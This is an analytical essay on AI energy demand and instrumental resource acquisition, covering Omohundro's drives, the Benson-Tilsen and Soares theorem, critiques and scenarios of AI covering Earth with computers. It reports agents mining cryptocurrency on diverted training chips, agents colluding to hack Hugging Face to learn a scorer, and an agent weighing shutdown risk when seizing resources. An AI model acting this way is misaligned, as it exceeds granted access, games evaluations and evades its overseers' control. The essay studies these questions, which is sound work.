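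Lovins also explains why forecasts run high. Developers often request power for one project at several sites, and some landowners request it only to raise the value of their land. One large American utility reportedly received requests for 80 to 90 gigawatts, but a former Microsoft energy executive thought that about 15 of those were likely to be real. According to a review that Lovins cites, American utilities' ten-year forecasts between 2006 and 2023 overestimated demand by an average of 17 percent.

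He estimates that the technical efficiency of AI quadruples roughly every year. At that rate, use of AI has to grow fourfold a year to keep electricity demand level. Use has grown faster than that so far, so electricity demand has kept rising. His examples are a good reason to doubt any particular forecast for 2030, but they don't show that the present growth isn't real.

### Separating cheaper compute from other causes

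Rising use alongside falling prices does not prove that the lower prices caused the rise. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) claims only that the two trends are "consistent with" a rebound. They are also consistent with demand that would have grown without the lower prices.

The IEA's figures for 2025 imply that the number of tasks rose fifteenfold. We assume that the price per task fell tenfold, as the energy per task did.

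| | Price caused all the growth | New users caused a 3-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Growth due to lower prices | 15-fold | 5-fold |
| Implied elasticity | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| Effect of efficiency on electricity use | Up 50 percent | Down 50 percent |

The threefold rise is the growth in active users that model providers reported. In the second column, efficiency halved electricity use while the new users tripled it, which gives the same 50 percent increase. Since both accounts give the same total, we can't tell from it which is right. It's also unclear whether to count the growth in users as an effect of efficiency. According to Ostrovsky, ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026. Many of them might never have come if falling costs had not allowed OpenAI to offer a free version.

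Ostrovsky writes that larger models outweigh the savings from efficiency, and that their greater ability attracts more customers. When a company uses a software gain to build a more capable model, the gain increases demand even if the product's price stays the same. Price elasticity doesn't capture this effect because it measures only how demand responds to price.

Launches of new models offer a small test. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues saw use of its predecessor fall by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model released the same month, seemed to add to total use without greatly reducing use of rival models. This increase is consistent with a rebound, but other changes in the same weeks may have caused it.

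All of this evidence comes from choices by human firms and their customers. The firms built data centres because they expected revenue or feared falling behind competitors, and an AI system acting for its own purposes might have neither reason. One person can read only so many chatbot answers a day, but the market can keep growing because lower prices bring in new users and new uses. A single system with one goal has no new customers to attract, so its energy use depends on how much it gains from each additional unit of energy.

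## Asking what the system's goals would do with more compute

How useful extra energy is to a single system depends on its goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the classic argument that an AI with almost any goal will want chips and power, even if nobody programmed it to want them, because they will help it pursue that goal.

### Acquisition and efficiency from one premise

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) starts from the premise that most goals take physical and computational resources, and that more resources usually allow better results. A system can then do better both by acquiring more resources and by getting more out of each one. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly opposes them. His earlier paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), lists efficiency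 and resource acquisition as separate drives, alongside self-preservation and creativity.

His example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot needs computation to choose its moves and could use money to buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to obtain both, even by breaking into computers or robbing banks. It also has a reason to improve its search algorithm early, because the work is done once and helps in every later game. It should acquire resources early too, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from getting them.

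A more efficient robot still benefits from acquiring more energy, because gains in efficiency and energy multiply. If the robot examines twice as many positions per joule, it doubles the total it can examine, and doubling its energy supply then doubles that total again. This extra energy remains useful as long as examining more positions helps the robot win more games.

Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, treats hardware the same way. He describes a mechanical computer, designed by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler, that would perform a billion FLOP/s on 60 nanowatts. He then imagines a home machine that uses a kilowatt, and never considers stopping at 60 nanowatts. A kilowatt would power more than ten billion of these processors, or about 17,000 brain-equivalents at the working value.

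To divide resources among its parts, a rational system follows what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle. He derives it from two programs that share a fixed amount of memory. If one of them would speed up more than the other from an extra megabyte, moving memory to it makes the pair faster overall. The best division is the one where an extra megabyte would help both equally:

> gain from one more unit here = gain from one more unit there

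He applies the same rule to the sizes of hearts and lungs, to companies, and to the time a system spends planning before it acts.

Suppose the chess robot has 100 units of computation to divide between searching for moves and studying openings. Using x units for search adds 8√x points to its rating, and using y units for study adds 6√y. These formulas are invented, but they have the diminishing returns that Omohundro expects. The robot then finds a search algorithm that does four times as much with each unit.

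| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Units for search | 64 | 88 |
| Units for study | 36 | 12 |
| Rating points gained | 100 | 171 |
| Gain from one more unit | 0.50 points | 0.85 points |

The robot shifts computation from study to search, and an extra unit is now worth about 70 percent more to it. If it had to pay for extra units, it would buy more of them than before. That result depends on the square roots, which never level off, unlike a saturating benefit.

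Omohundro thinks people can counteract the drives. He wants developers to give AI systems cooperative goals, and he wants laws and enforcement to restrain these systems as they do people. The drives don't depend on malice. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that building a galaxy full of happy beings takes matter and energy, just as making paperclips does.

### The Benson-Tilsen and Soares theorem

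Many people found Omohundro's argument obvious, and many others found it absurd. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned it into a mathematical model so that both groups could see which assumptions it needs. A convergent instrumental goal is a subgoal that helps with many different final goals, as getting money does for people.

The model divides the universe into regions, numbered 1 to n. Region i has a state sᵢ, and the agent values that state at Uᵢ(sᵢ). The value of the whole universe is the sum:

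> U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent also has a pool of resources, R, which can include energy, matter or a technology. At each step it divides R among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Its actions change the region's state and may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent picks the plan that gives the highest U at the end.

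An agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same for every possible state. It then cares about the region only as a source of things to use elsewhere. A cheap lunch is a plan for one region that may need resources to begin with, but gives them all back and produces something extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer solar panels as an example, since they take energy to make and later repay it. (Their formal definition is stricter and requires repayment at every step, so a panel that takes years to pay off qualifies only if one step lasts that long.)

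Suppose an agent has 100 units and pursues its goal in region A, where each unit it spends is worth one point. The agent is indifferent to region B, but exploiting B takes 10 units and returns 50 at the next step.

| | Leaves B alone | Exploits B |
|---|---|---|
| Units at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Units spent on B | 0 | 10 |
| Units returned by B | 0 | 50 |
| Units available for A | 100 | 140 |
| Score | 100 | 140 |

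For the theorem, let u be the best score that the agent can reach outside B without any of B's resources. Here u is 100. The theorem applies if there is a cheap lunch in B and a plan for the other regions that together meet these conditions:

1. Exploiting B uses only resources that the other plan leaves free at the time.
2. B's output supplies the extra resources that the other plan needs.
3. The other plan scores more than u.

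If the agent is indifferent to B, every optimal strategy then includes at least one action that takes new resources from B. A strategy that takes nothing from B scores at most u elsewhere, and B adds the same constant to the score whatever happens there. The strategy that uses B's resources therefore always scores higher.

The theorem assumes an agent that always finds the best plan, which requires it to foresee the results of everything it might do. It also assumes that the agent stands outside the world it acts on, and that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. People and other AI systems appear only as parts of a region whose reactions the agent can predict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge these limits and take the theorem as a guide to what an imperfect system would do if it could work out how.

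In the model, efficiency affects the amount of resources needed to exploit a region. Suppose four regions each return 50 units, and better machines then cut the resources needed to exploit each one to a quarter of the original amount.

| Region | Cost before | Net gain before | Cost after | Net gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 40 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 7.5 | 42.5 |
| D | 60 | −10 | 15 | 35 |
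| E | 240 | −190 | 60 | −10 |

At first only B and C are worth exploiting, for a total gain of 60 units. Afterwards D is too, and the total gain rises to 125. D might be a remote site where power plants and chips once used more resources than they produced. An indifferent agent leaves D alone only while exploiting it is inefficient.

The theorem guarantees just one action that takes resources, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares add a toy world to show how much an agent can take. Each region of this world is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one. The agent wants 1s in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to a region, and the other regions hold at least as many 0s as that region has bits, it burns all of that region's bits or all but one.

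Under that proviso, if the region has 100 bits and the others hold only five 0s, burning five bits supplies all the energy the agent can use, and the remaining 95 are useless to it.

### Goals that run out of uses for resources

The second case in the toy world is a saturating goal, which more resources stop advancing after some point. Here u may already be the highest possible score, in which case the theorem doesn't imply that the agent has a reason to exploit B. Greater efficiency can create this situation. If full success in region A takes 120 units, an agent with 100 has a reason to exploit B. If better software halves the requirement to 60, the agent has more than it needs. This case is the strongest support for the claim that an efficient system would need little.

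Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal, such as making a fixed number of paperclips, can't be completely certain that it has succeeded. It could use more resources to count the paperclips again, then to test the counting equipment, and so on. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if using extra resources doesn't interfere with anything else the agent cares about, even a tiny gain is enough reason to continue.

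How much this matters depends on how much value the agent loses by making each check. Suppose the agent starts with a 1 percent chance of having miscounted, values success at 1, and removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt with each check. The gains are 0.009, 0.0009, 0.00009 and so on, and they never reach zero. If the agent loses nothing by checking, it never stops. If it loses 0.00001 with each check, it stops after three.

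If efficiency gains let each check use a thousandth of the resources, the agent would stop after six checks instead of three, but those six would use only one five-hundredth of what the three did. So the wish for certainty doesn't have to create a large demand for resources, at least when doubt shrinks this quickly. Doubt may shrink far more slowly when the agent has to protect its success against rivals, accidents and rare disasters for centuries.

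A goal can also have a clear end point and still take an unknown amount of work to reach. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recall a speculation by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that a system trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might use up the Earth to build computers that search for a proof. One proof would achieve the goal, but until the system found one, every extra computer would improve its chances.

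Designers might instead build a system that accepts any plan meeting a set standard, an idea dating to the economist Herbert Simon in 1956. Such a system wouldn't need to take more resources than the standard requires, but it could still choose an extravagant plan that qualifies. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that it could meet the standard by building a second system that maximises without limit.

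### Reasons to leave a region alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend their theorem to agents that value a region for its own sake. Let Δ be the largest difference in value that any change to B could make to the agent. If the agent can score more than u + Δ elsewhere by using B's resources, it will still take some of them.

In the example, exploiting B gains the agent 40 points in region A. If doing so also destroys something in B that the agent values at 50 points, the agent leaves B alone. If better software then makes each unit spent in A worth two points, the score is 200 without B and 280 with it. The gain of 80 points now exceeds the loss of 50, so the agent exploits B even though it cares about B as much as before. A fixed amount of concern therefore protects a region less as the agent becomes more efficient. An absolute rule against taking B would not weaken.

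An agent can also care about a region without leaving it alone. In the toy world, an agent that values 1s in a region turns as many of the region's bits as it can into 1s and burns the rest. People who live in a region need an agent that cares about what they want for it, which is much harder to specify than concern for the region itself.

Even an indifferent agent has no reason to take resources that require more to acquire than they return. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would protect the Earth, since each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. That averages about 116 watts, so 20 square metres receive roughly as much power as one brain-equivalent uses in a 2026 data centre, before conversion losses. They add that the Earth's resources would still have value despite the larger supplies in space.

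But taking things from people is riskier than collecting sunlight. Suppose seizing B carries a probability p that its owners shut the agent down, leaving it with a score of zero. Seizing B then scores (1 − p) × 140 on average, compared with a guaranteed 100 for leaving B alone, so the agent should try it if p is below about 29 percent. If it could instead buy B's 50 units for 15, it would be sure to score 135, and seizing B would be better only if p were below about 4 percent.

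Critics of Omohundro, such as Mark Waser, have argued that trade and cooperation are themselves useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this as long as trade gains the system more than force would. In the example, whether it does depends on p, which a system much more powerful than humanity could make very small. More efficient computing could also lower p if it let the system run more copies of itself to plan and carry out a seizure.

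The system might also see a danger in becoming more powerful. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an AI that begins with no resources, in an economy where strong agents can take from weak ones. To become strong, the AI may have to create a system with powers it lacks. It then faces the same problem people have with it, because the new system might take the resources for its own ends. Under some assumptions about how AIs improve themselves, the AI does best not to create the new system. An AI that could gain power without creating a potential rival would not have this reason to limit itself.

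### Goals with no meaning outside a task

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project, rejects the chess robot example altogether. A chess program searches through chess moves, and its designers defined its goal only for that search. No amount of computing power could lead it to rob a bank, because robbing a bank is not a chess move. In the theorem's terms, the program has no available action in region B, so it cannot gain resources there.

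This is a good objection to Omohundro's claim if the claim covers ordinary chess programs, which play better with more computation but can't seek it out. The post considers the reply that a system might search a wider range of actions, but argues that this begs the question. Its example is that if we teach chess to an armed drone, we shouldn't be surprised when the drone shoots its opponent.

The reply is fair, though, for systems that can take a wide range of actions. A coding agent can write and run programs, open network connections and use other people's services, even if its task is as narrow as a game of chess.

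### Criticisms by Gallow and Thorstad

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent would choose if its desires were picked at random. He finds some general tendencies, including a preference for options that leave less to chance and for those that keep more choices open later. He does not find a general tendency to acquire resources. He concludes that instrumental convergence is at best weak support for Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

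A simple case shows why open choices matter. An agent can go through one of two doors. The left door leads to a single outcome, and the right door lets it choose among four others. If it ranks all five outcomes at random, its favourite is behind the right door four times out of five. By this reasoning, resources matter only if they give the agent more choices.

A defender of Omohundro can answer that compute is about as flexible as resources get, so having more of it usually does keep more choices open. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume in their model that extra resources never reduce what an agent can do. But acquiring those resources can reduce it. A system that breaks into a data centre may lose its operators' trust, and with it most of its choices. Whether acquisition opens or closes more choices depends on the situation, which a random selection of goals can't settle. Developers also don't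 pick goals at random, and the goals that training produces may favour acquisition more or less than random ones would.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, separates two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that resources or power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that AI systems would pursue resources or power so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future. He argues that the formal results people cite don't establish the second claim.

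Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that rational agents will "tend to seize all available resources", but their theorem shows only that an optimal strategy takes something from B, and a single solar panel in a desert would meet that condition.

They could answer by dividing B into a thousand small plots and applying the theorem to each. If every plot meets the conditions, the agent takes something from all of them. But each plot has to improve the agent's score even after the agent has used the other 999, and has to be worth the effort and risk of taking it. How much the agent takes therefore depends on whether its goal saturates and on how dangerous taking is. The theorem doesn't establish how common such goals would be in real systems.

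### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

Developers now let AI systems use tools and act over many steps, so there is some evidence about what such systems do with resources nobody offered them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) counts acquiring or using such resources as overreach, along with escaping from test environments and getting around safeguards.

The clearest published case of an agent misusing compute is in *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's report on its agent model ROME. During reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a network fault or an outside attack, then found from its training records that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted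 graphics chips from training to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had prompted it to and its tasks didn't require it.

Like Omohundro's chess robot, the agent gained access to compute for a purpose nobody gave it, but this doesn't show that it had a standing desire for compute. Such a desire would be a tendency to seek compute across many different tasks and to hold on to it. Alibaba had already assigned these chips to training, so the agent changed their use without adding to them. Mining also uses up compute to earn money. An agent that wanted compute would have to spend that money on more of it, and the team doesn't report any such purchase.

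The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training. This is odd because an instrumental action serves some further goal, and the team says the task didn't require mining and doesn't identify another goal it could have served. The agent might simply have tried out commands it had learned from code on the internet. The mining happened in several runs with no clear pattern over time, which fits that explanation but doesn't confirm it.

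In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The motive here is better documented. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and some had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel they weren't supposed to have, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They already knew how to work out the answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check their methods, and the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

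So the agents wanted information from Hugging Face, rather than compute. They did use a cloud computer that someone else had rented, but mainly as a more convenient way to reach the internet. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or crashed their own runs, to find something out for the group. That is hard to explain if each agent was trying to keep as much compute as it could.

The incident still supports part of Omohundro's argument. The agents had the narrow goal of scoring well on a test, and it led them to take things outside the test that looked useful. This suggests that a goal defined within a task can lead a system outside it. If the agents had lacked computing power, they might well have taken that. To find out whether agents want compute even when it doesn't help with their task, researchers would have to compare tasks where more compute helps with tasks where it doesn't,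 and see whether the agents take it in both. METR could not do this because its agreement with OpenAI excluded investigating whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced it.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find that the agents were stealing answers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that their real motive didn't reassure her, because within six months hacks of this kind had grown from single agents editing their own tests to hundreds of agents cooperating for days. She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group would need compute for as long as it existed, whatever its goal.

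## Comparing growth by miniaturization with growth by expansion

A system that can always use more computation to further its goals can get it through miniaturization, by doing more with each joule and gram, or through expansion, by using more power, land and material. Some writers expect miniaturization to be so advantageous that advanced systems will end up tiny. If they are right, a system could have unlimited ambitions while its physical footprint shrinks.

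### The case for going inward

In the boldest version, the futurist John Smart proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilization moves into "inner space", where it computes at ever smaller, denser and more efficient scales until it reaches something like a black hole (*The transcension hypothesis*, 2012). He compares this to biological development, in which identical twins differ in many details but pass through the same stages of life. He thinks civilizations also share a course of development, and that those that stay in ordinary space would be rare developmental failures.

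Smart offers this partly as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no other civilizations in a universe with so many stars. One prediction he draws from it is that every civilization's stray radio signals should stop as it matures.

In a 2021 essay, Smart adds that the most complex networks in history have always moved towards greater density. This is plausible for computers, but their total use of resources can grow even as they become denser. Chips have become much denser while the world's data centres have used more and more electricity. A civilization whose development ended in a black hole would also have a reason to collect all the matter it could, because the entropy a black hole can hold rises with the square of its mass. Two black holes that merge can therefore hold up to twice as much entropy as they could apart.

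In *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, Cannell (2011) reached a similar conclusion from economics and the speed of light. The essay starts with the speed of thought. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while chips cycle billions of times, so an electronic mind built like a brain might think a million times faster than we do, or a billion times faster with better hardware.

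| | A million times human speed | A billion times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Real time for one subjective year | 32 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Distance light travels in one subjective second | 300 metres | 30 centimetres |
| Subjective wait for a 0.2-second message across the world | 2 days | 6 years |
| Subjective wait for a message from the nearest star | 4 million years | 4 billion years |

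A mind that draws on all its knowledge for each decision has to be small enough for signals to cross it quickly. Cannell thinks that at the higher speed, its core would have to fit in a desktop computer's case. He expects everything farther away to seem impossibly remote, and cultures to drift apart as they did before the telegraph. His figure of 300 centimetres for the distance light travels at the higher speed is ten times too large.

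This limits the size of one mind, but not the number of minds. A billion desktop-sized minds would fill a great many data centres.

Another objection, from the thread below the essay, is that if fast thinking splits the world into billions of isolated cultures, at least one of them is more likely to leave. A traveller could also slow its own thinking until the trip seemed short. Cannell replied that speed was not really the issue. He conceded that a fast thinker would find waiting for better chips just as tedious as waiting for a starship, so impatience is no reason to prefer one over the other.

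Cannell's main argument is about return on investment. A starship takes an enormous amount of energy and perhaps hundreds of years to establish one colony, while better chips could double a population of AI systems every few years without any expansion into space. A system that aims to make as many copies of itself as possible should therefore invest in chips, and should consider other stars only when that growth stalls. Settling the Moon, Mars and Antarctica would become worthwhile long before then. He asks why nobody has colonized Antarctica if expansion is worthwhile.

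He also uses the Fermi paradox as evidence. Aliens are either common or absent, and advanced civilizations either expand or go inward, which gives four combinations. Since we see no aliens expanding, he rules out the combination in which aliens are common and civilizations expand, which makes inward growth more likely. If all four combinations were equally likely at first, the probability of inward growth rises from 50 to 67 percent. But if we begin with only a 10 percent chance that aliens are common, it rises from 50 to just 53 percent, because the absence of aliens would explain the observation equally well.

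### The replies to Cannell

Several commenters disputed the assumption that inward growth can continue. One argued that minds a million times faster than ours would exhaust the possible improvements in chips within a few years of real time, and that competition for resources would follow, with an unbeatable lead for whoever had colonized early. Cannell answered that growth had been exponential throughout history, and that a far more advanced civilization might create matter or even new universes. Another commenter said that known physics points to limits, so we should assign most of the probability to futures that have them.

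According to the same reply, some efficiency improvements will be easy and others very hard, and a civilization will spend most of its time stuck on the hard ones. Extra resources are useful then because they support the research needed to achieve those improvements. Cannell objected that a colony ten light years away could contribute almost nothing to fast thinkers at home. That is a good objection to expanding to other stars, but it doesn't apply to nearby resources such as a second power station.

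A third reply was that even if most minds prefer not to expand, the few that do will eventually control most of the resources. An argument that most minds wouldn't expand therefore has to be extremely strong before we can conclude much from it about the long run. Suppose there are 1,000 independent systems and each has a 1 percent chance of expanding. The chance that none expands is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. This calculation doesn't hold if the systems all think alike, or if one of them can stop the others.

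Cannell's later work also weakens his essay. By 2023 he thought graphics chips were only one to two orders of magnitude from their practical limits. That leaves three to seven doublings, which could happen within a couple of decades.

### Counting the doublings

Both kinds of growth can be measured in doublings:

> doublings left = log₂ (final amount ÷ present amount)

The miniaturization figures below use the efficiency limits for conventional transistors and for machines that erase bits. A million-fold gain in efficiency would fall slightly short of the Landauer limit with the fewest possible erasures. Except in the third row, the expansion figures start from the 20 terawatts of power that people use for all purposes.

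| Route | Gain | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| Inward, to the estimated limit of today's transistors | 200-fold | 8 |
| Inward, to a million times today's efficiency | 1,000,000-fold | 20 |
| Outward, from AI data centres' 29.6 gigawatts to 20 terawatts | 680-fold | 9 |
| Outward, from 20 terawatts to all sunlight reaching Earth | 8,600-fold | 13 |
| Outward, from 20 terawatts to the Sun's whole output | 1.9 × 10¹³-fold | 44 |

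Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and the Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Sharma allows only 10¹⁶ watts for a civilization that harnesses its planet's sunlight. That level would be 9 doublings away instead of 13.

Cannell compares miniaturizing chips with sending out starships, which leaves out the 44 doublings available from expanding around our own star. If efficiency doubled every two years, the 20 doublings available from miniaturization would be finished in 40 years, before a slow starship reached its destination. After that, hardware could grow only by expansion. His argument is a good reason to miniaturize first, but not a reason to forgo expansion.

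Growth by expansion between stars slows with distance, which helps his case. Inside the solar system, machines that build more machines could keep doubling for a long time. Between stars, even a civilization spreading at the speed of light can reach only a sphere whose radius grows by one light year per year. Doubling the sphere's volume means increasing its radius by 26 percent, which takes at least 26 years when the radius is 100 light years and at least 2,600 years when it is 10,000 light years.

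On Earth, AI builders have recently pursued expansion and efficiency at the same time, which doesn't fit the idea that inward growth always comes first. The capacity of the large AI sites that the IEA tracks grew tenfold in the two years to September 2026, which is more than three doublings. In the four years between the H100 and Rubin, 16-bit operations per joule rose by 23 percent, or about a third of one doubling. Efficiency rose more with shorter number formats, and software that needs a third as many operations each year as the year before would add another three doublings in two years.

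A highly capable AI has good reason to pursue both miniaturization and expansion, because the gains multiply. Operations per second equal power times operations per joule, so 20 doublings of efficiency and 44 doublings of power give 64 doublings of computation. The next table shows the number of brain-equivalents for each combination, starting from 2.4 kilowatts per brain-equivalent and ignoring losses in converting sunlight into electricity.

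| Hardware | 20 terawatts | All sunlight reaching Earth | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 data centre | 8 × 10⁹ | 7 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²³ |
| 200 times more efficient | 2 × 10¹² | 1 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| A million times more efficient | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²⁹ |

An agent with a saturating goal could stop in the first column, or well before it. If the agent's benefit instead follows a power law, each step down the table makes every step to the right more valuable.

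### What reversible computing would change

Reversible computing has no fixed ceiling on operations per joule, so in principle growth by miniaturization would have no end point. Cannell argued in the thread that a couple of watts could then power any amount of computation, but this is true only if there is no limit on how long the computation can take.

The reason is that a reversible machine saves energy by running slowly. Suppose N identical devices each perform s operations per second, and each operation loses energy in proportion to the speed, e × s. Then:

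> computation per second = N × s
>
> power = N × e × s²

Combining the two gives:

> computation per second = √(N × power ÷ e)

At constant power, doubling the computation takes four times as many devices. Doubling it twenty times would therefore take 40 doublings of the hardware, or about a trillion times as many devices. Better devices would lower e and reduce the number needed, but a reversible computer limited to a few watts would still need more matter to do more computation.

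Memory is another constraint. A commenter in the thread pointed out that a machine that takes in information from the outside world can't undo those inputs by running backwards. It has to either store them, which eventually fills its memory, or erase them, which uses at least the Landauer limit of energy per bit.

Taylor (2025), in *on eating the sun*, explains why even an ideal computer would benefit from more material. Reversible computing would let a computer use up its energy slowly, but physics also limits how fast a computer with a given amount of energy can run and how much it can store. Nearly all the energy in ordinary matter is in its mass. By a formula from the physicist Seth Lloyd, one kilogram could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ elementary operations per second. That is almost 120 doublings beyond a kilogram of hardware that computes as much as one brain, and nobody knows how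 to get near this limit. But two kilograms could do twice as much, and the Sun contains most of the mass within four light years.

### Turning Earth into a computer

In *Prediction*, the writer Karl von Wendt (2023) expects a highly capable AI's footprint to grow rather than shrink. He considers an AI that wants to make as many squiggles as possible, a stand-in for any pointless goal. He thinks converting the planet into squiggles straight away, as people often imagine, would be a poor plan, because a more intelligent system might find a way to convert most of the reachable universe. The AI might also have to outwit a rival it hasn't yet met. It should therefore build computers first, and keep building them for as long as more intelligence improves its prospects, perhaps for millions of years. He expects the same from an AI with almost any goal that has no deadline, so he predicts that an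 AI beyond human control would cover Earth's surface with computers and kill everything living there.

One commenter doubted that more intelligence is always useful. The commenter argued that no system, however clever, can beat a chess master after giving up enough pieces, so beyond some point it would build factories instead of computers. Von Wendt answered that some problems, such as predicting the future, always benefit from more computation. That is true, but it matters only for a system whose goal depends on those problems. His more general answer is that no system can be completely certain that it has no rivals. How strongly this supports his view depends on how quickly the system's doubt shrinks and how many resources each further precaution takes.

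Another objection was that a system might prefer results now. If next year's results have to be 10 percent larger than this year's to be worth as much to it, it should accept a delay of t years for a gain of G only if:

> G > 1.1^t

The system should wait up to about 145 years for a plan that yields a million times as much, but only 24 years for a tenfold gain. Even a very impatient system could therefore spend a long time building computers if it expected a millionfold gain.

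Sharma gives numbers for footprints of this size but does not predict that they will occur. His scale multiplies the power available to a civilization by the fraction it uses for computing and by the operations it gets per joule. Data centres used only about 0.24 percent of the world's energy in 2024, so he concludes that people's choices about how to use energy limit machine computation more than physics does. He considers the full sunlight reaching Earth the most power relevant to any reasonable time horizon, and he treats anything beyond it as a thought experiment.

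His levels come from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilizations by whether they command the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024) argue that this ranking is better understood as a "luminosity limit", the most energy that a civilization could harvest, than as a path that every civilization follows, which is how readers often take it. Von Wendt's argument tries to answer a separate question, whether anyone would want to harvest that much.

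### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) predicts that this heat will become the main limit on AI's growth in the coming decades. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Fossil and nuclear power add new heat, while solar and wind power mostly redirect energy that would have warmed the planet anyway.

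They give no figure for how much heat Earth could take, but a simple calculation gives a rough one. Earth radiates about 240 watts per square metre, as an ideal radiator would at 255 kelvin. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so for small changes:

> warming ≈ (255 ÷ 4) × (extra heat ÷ 240)

Without climate feedbacks, warming the planet by one degree would take 3.8 extra watts per square metre, or about 1,900 terawatts in total. Feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, nearly triple the warming, so about 660 terawatts would be enough. That is 33 times present energy use, or five doublings.

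AI is a long way from this. The heat from 29.6 gigawatts of AI data centres warms the planet by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree, far less than the carbon dioxide from any fossil fuel they burn does. Reaching 660 terawatts would take more than 14 doublings. The IEA's forecasts for data centre electricity imply one doubling about every five years, which would take about 70 years. If large AI sites somehow kept growing tenfold every two years, it would take about nine years.

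Solar power raises the limit that heat places on growth but doesn't remove it. Earth reflects about 30 percent of the sunlight it receives, and dark panels on bright ground absorb light that would have gone back to space. A system that captured all 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight would raise the heat Earth has to radiate by 43 percent, causing 24 degrees of warming before any feedbacks. People therefore could not survive all 13 of the doublings available on Earth.

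More efficient chips allow more computation within any limit on heat. If each brain-equivalent uses 2.4 kilowatts, 660 terawatts would run about 275 billion of them, and chips 200 times more efficient would run 55 trillion on the same power. Zhu and Zhu hope that AI will also reduce heat elsewhere, for example by planning better routes for ships. They expect the savings to exceed AI's own consumption at first. Later, a highly automated economy might expand until its computers used more than they saved. Zhu and Zhu call this an extreme Jevons paradox. The point where it happens in their graph is illustrative and not based on data.

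Zhu and Zhu regard moving computers off the planet as the obvious long-term solution to heat, though they warn that space is a poor place to get rid of it. Without air or water to carry heat away, a computer there has to radiate it. At 300 kelvin, a flat panel radiates about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre needs 1.1 square kilometres of radiator. Solar panels that turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would need 3.7 square kilometres to power it. Since the radiators would be smaller than the solar panels, cooling alone doesn't rule out the move, but launching or manufacturing all this equipment is a harder problem.

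A commenter on von Wendt's prediction also favoured orbit, because a solid ball is the worst shape for cooling, having the least surface for its volume. Von Wendt agreed that a swarm around the Sun might be best eventually, but thought that covering Earth would come first. The limit on heat depends on whether it is meant to protect people or machines. People need Earth to stay within a few degrees of its present temperature, but chips can run much hotter, and a hotter planet radiates more heat. A system that cared about people might therefore leave for space early, while an indifferent one could stay until Earth was too hot for its machines.

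### Whether abundance elsewhere would protect people

*AI's Will Save Us All* (Tipler, 2015) argues that AI systems will have no reason for violence because they can expand into the rest of the universe, while humans are adapted to a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet. It says AI systems "will leave the Earth, and never look back". Tipler, a mathematical physicist, compares them with the early humans who left the East African Rift Valley, and asks whether anyone wants to go back.

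Millions of people live in the Rift Valley today, so the comparison doesn't show that those who leave a place abandon it. Tipler also suggests that the AI systems might take the Moon and Mars apart, but he doesn't explain why they would spare Earth.

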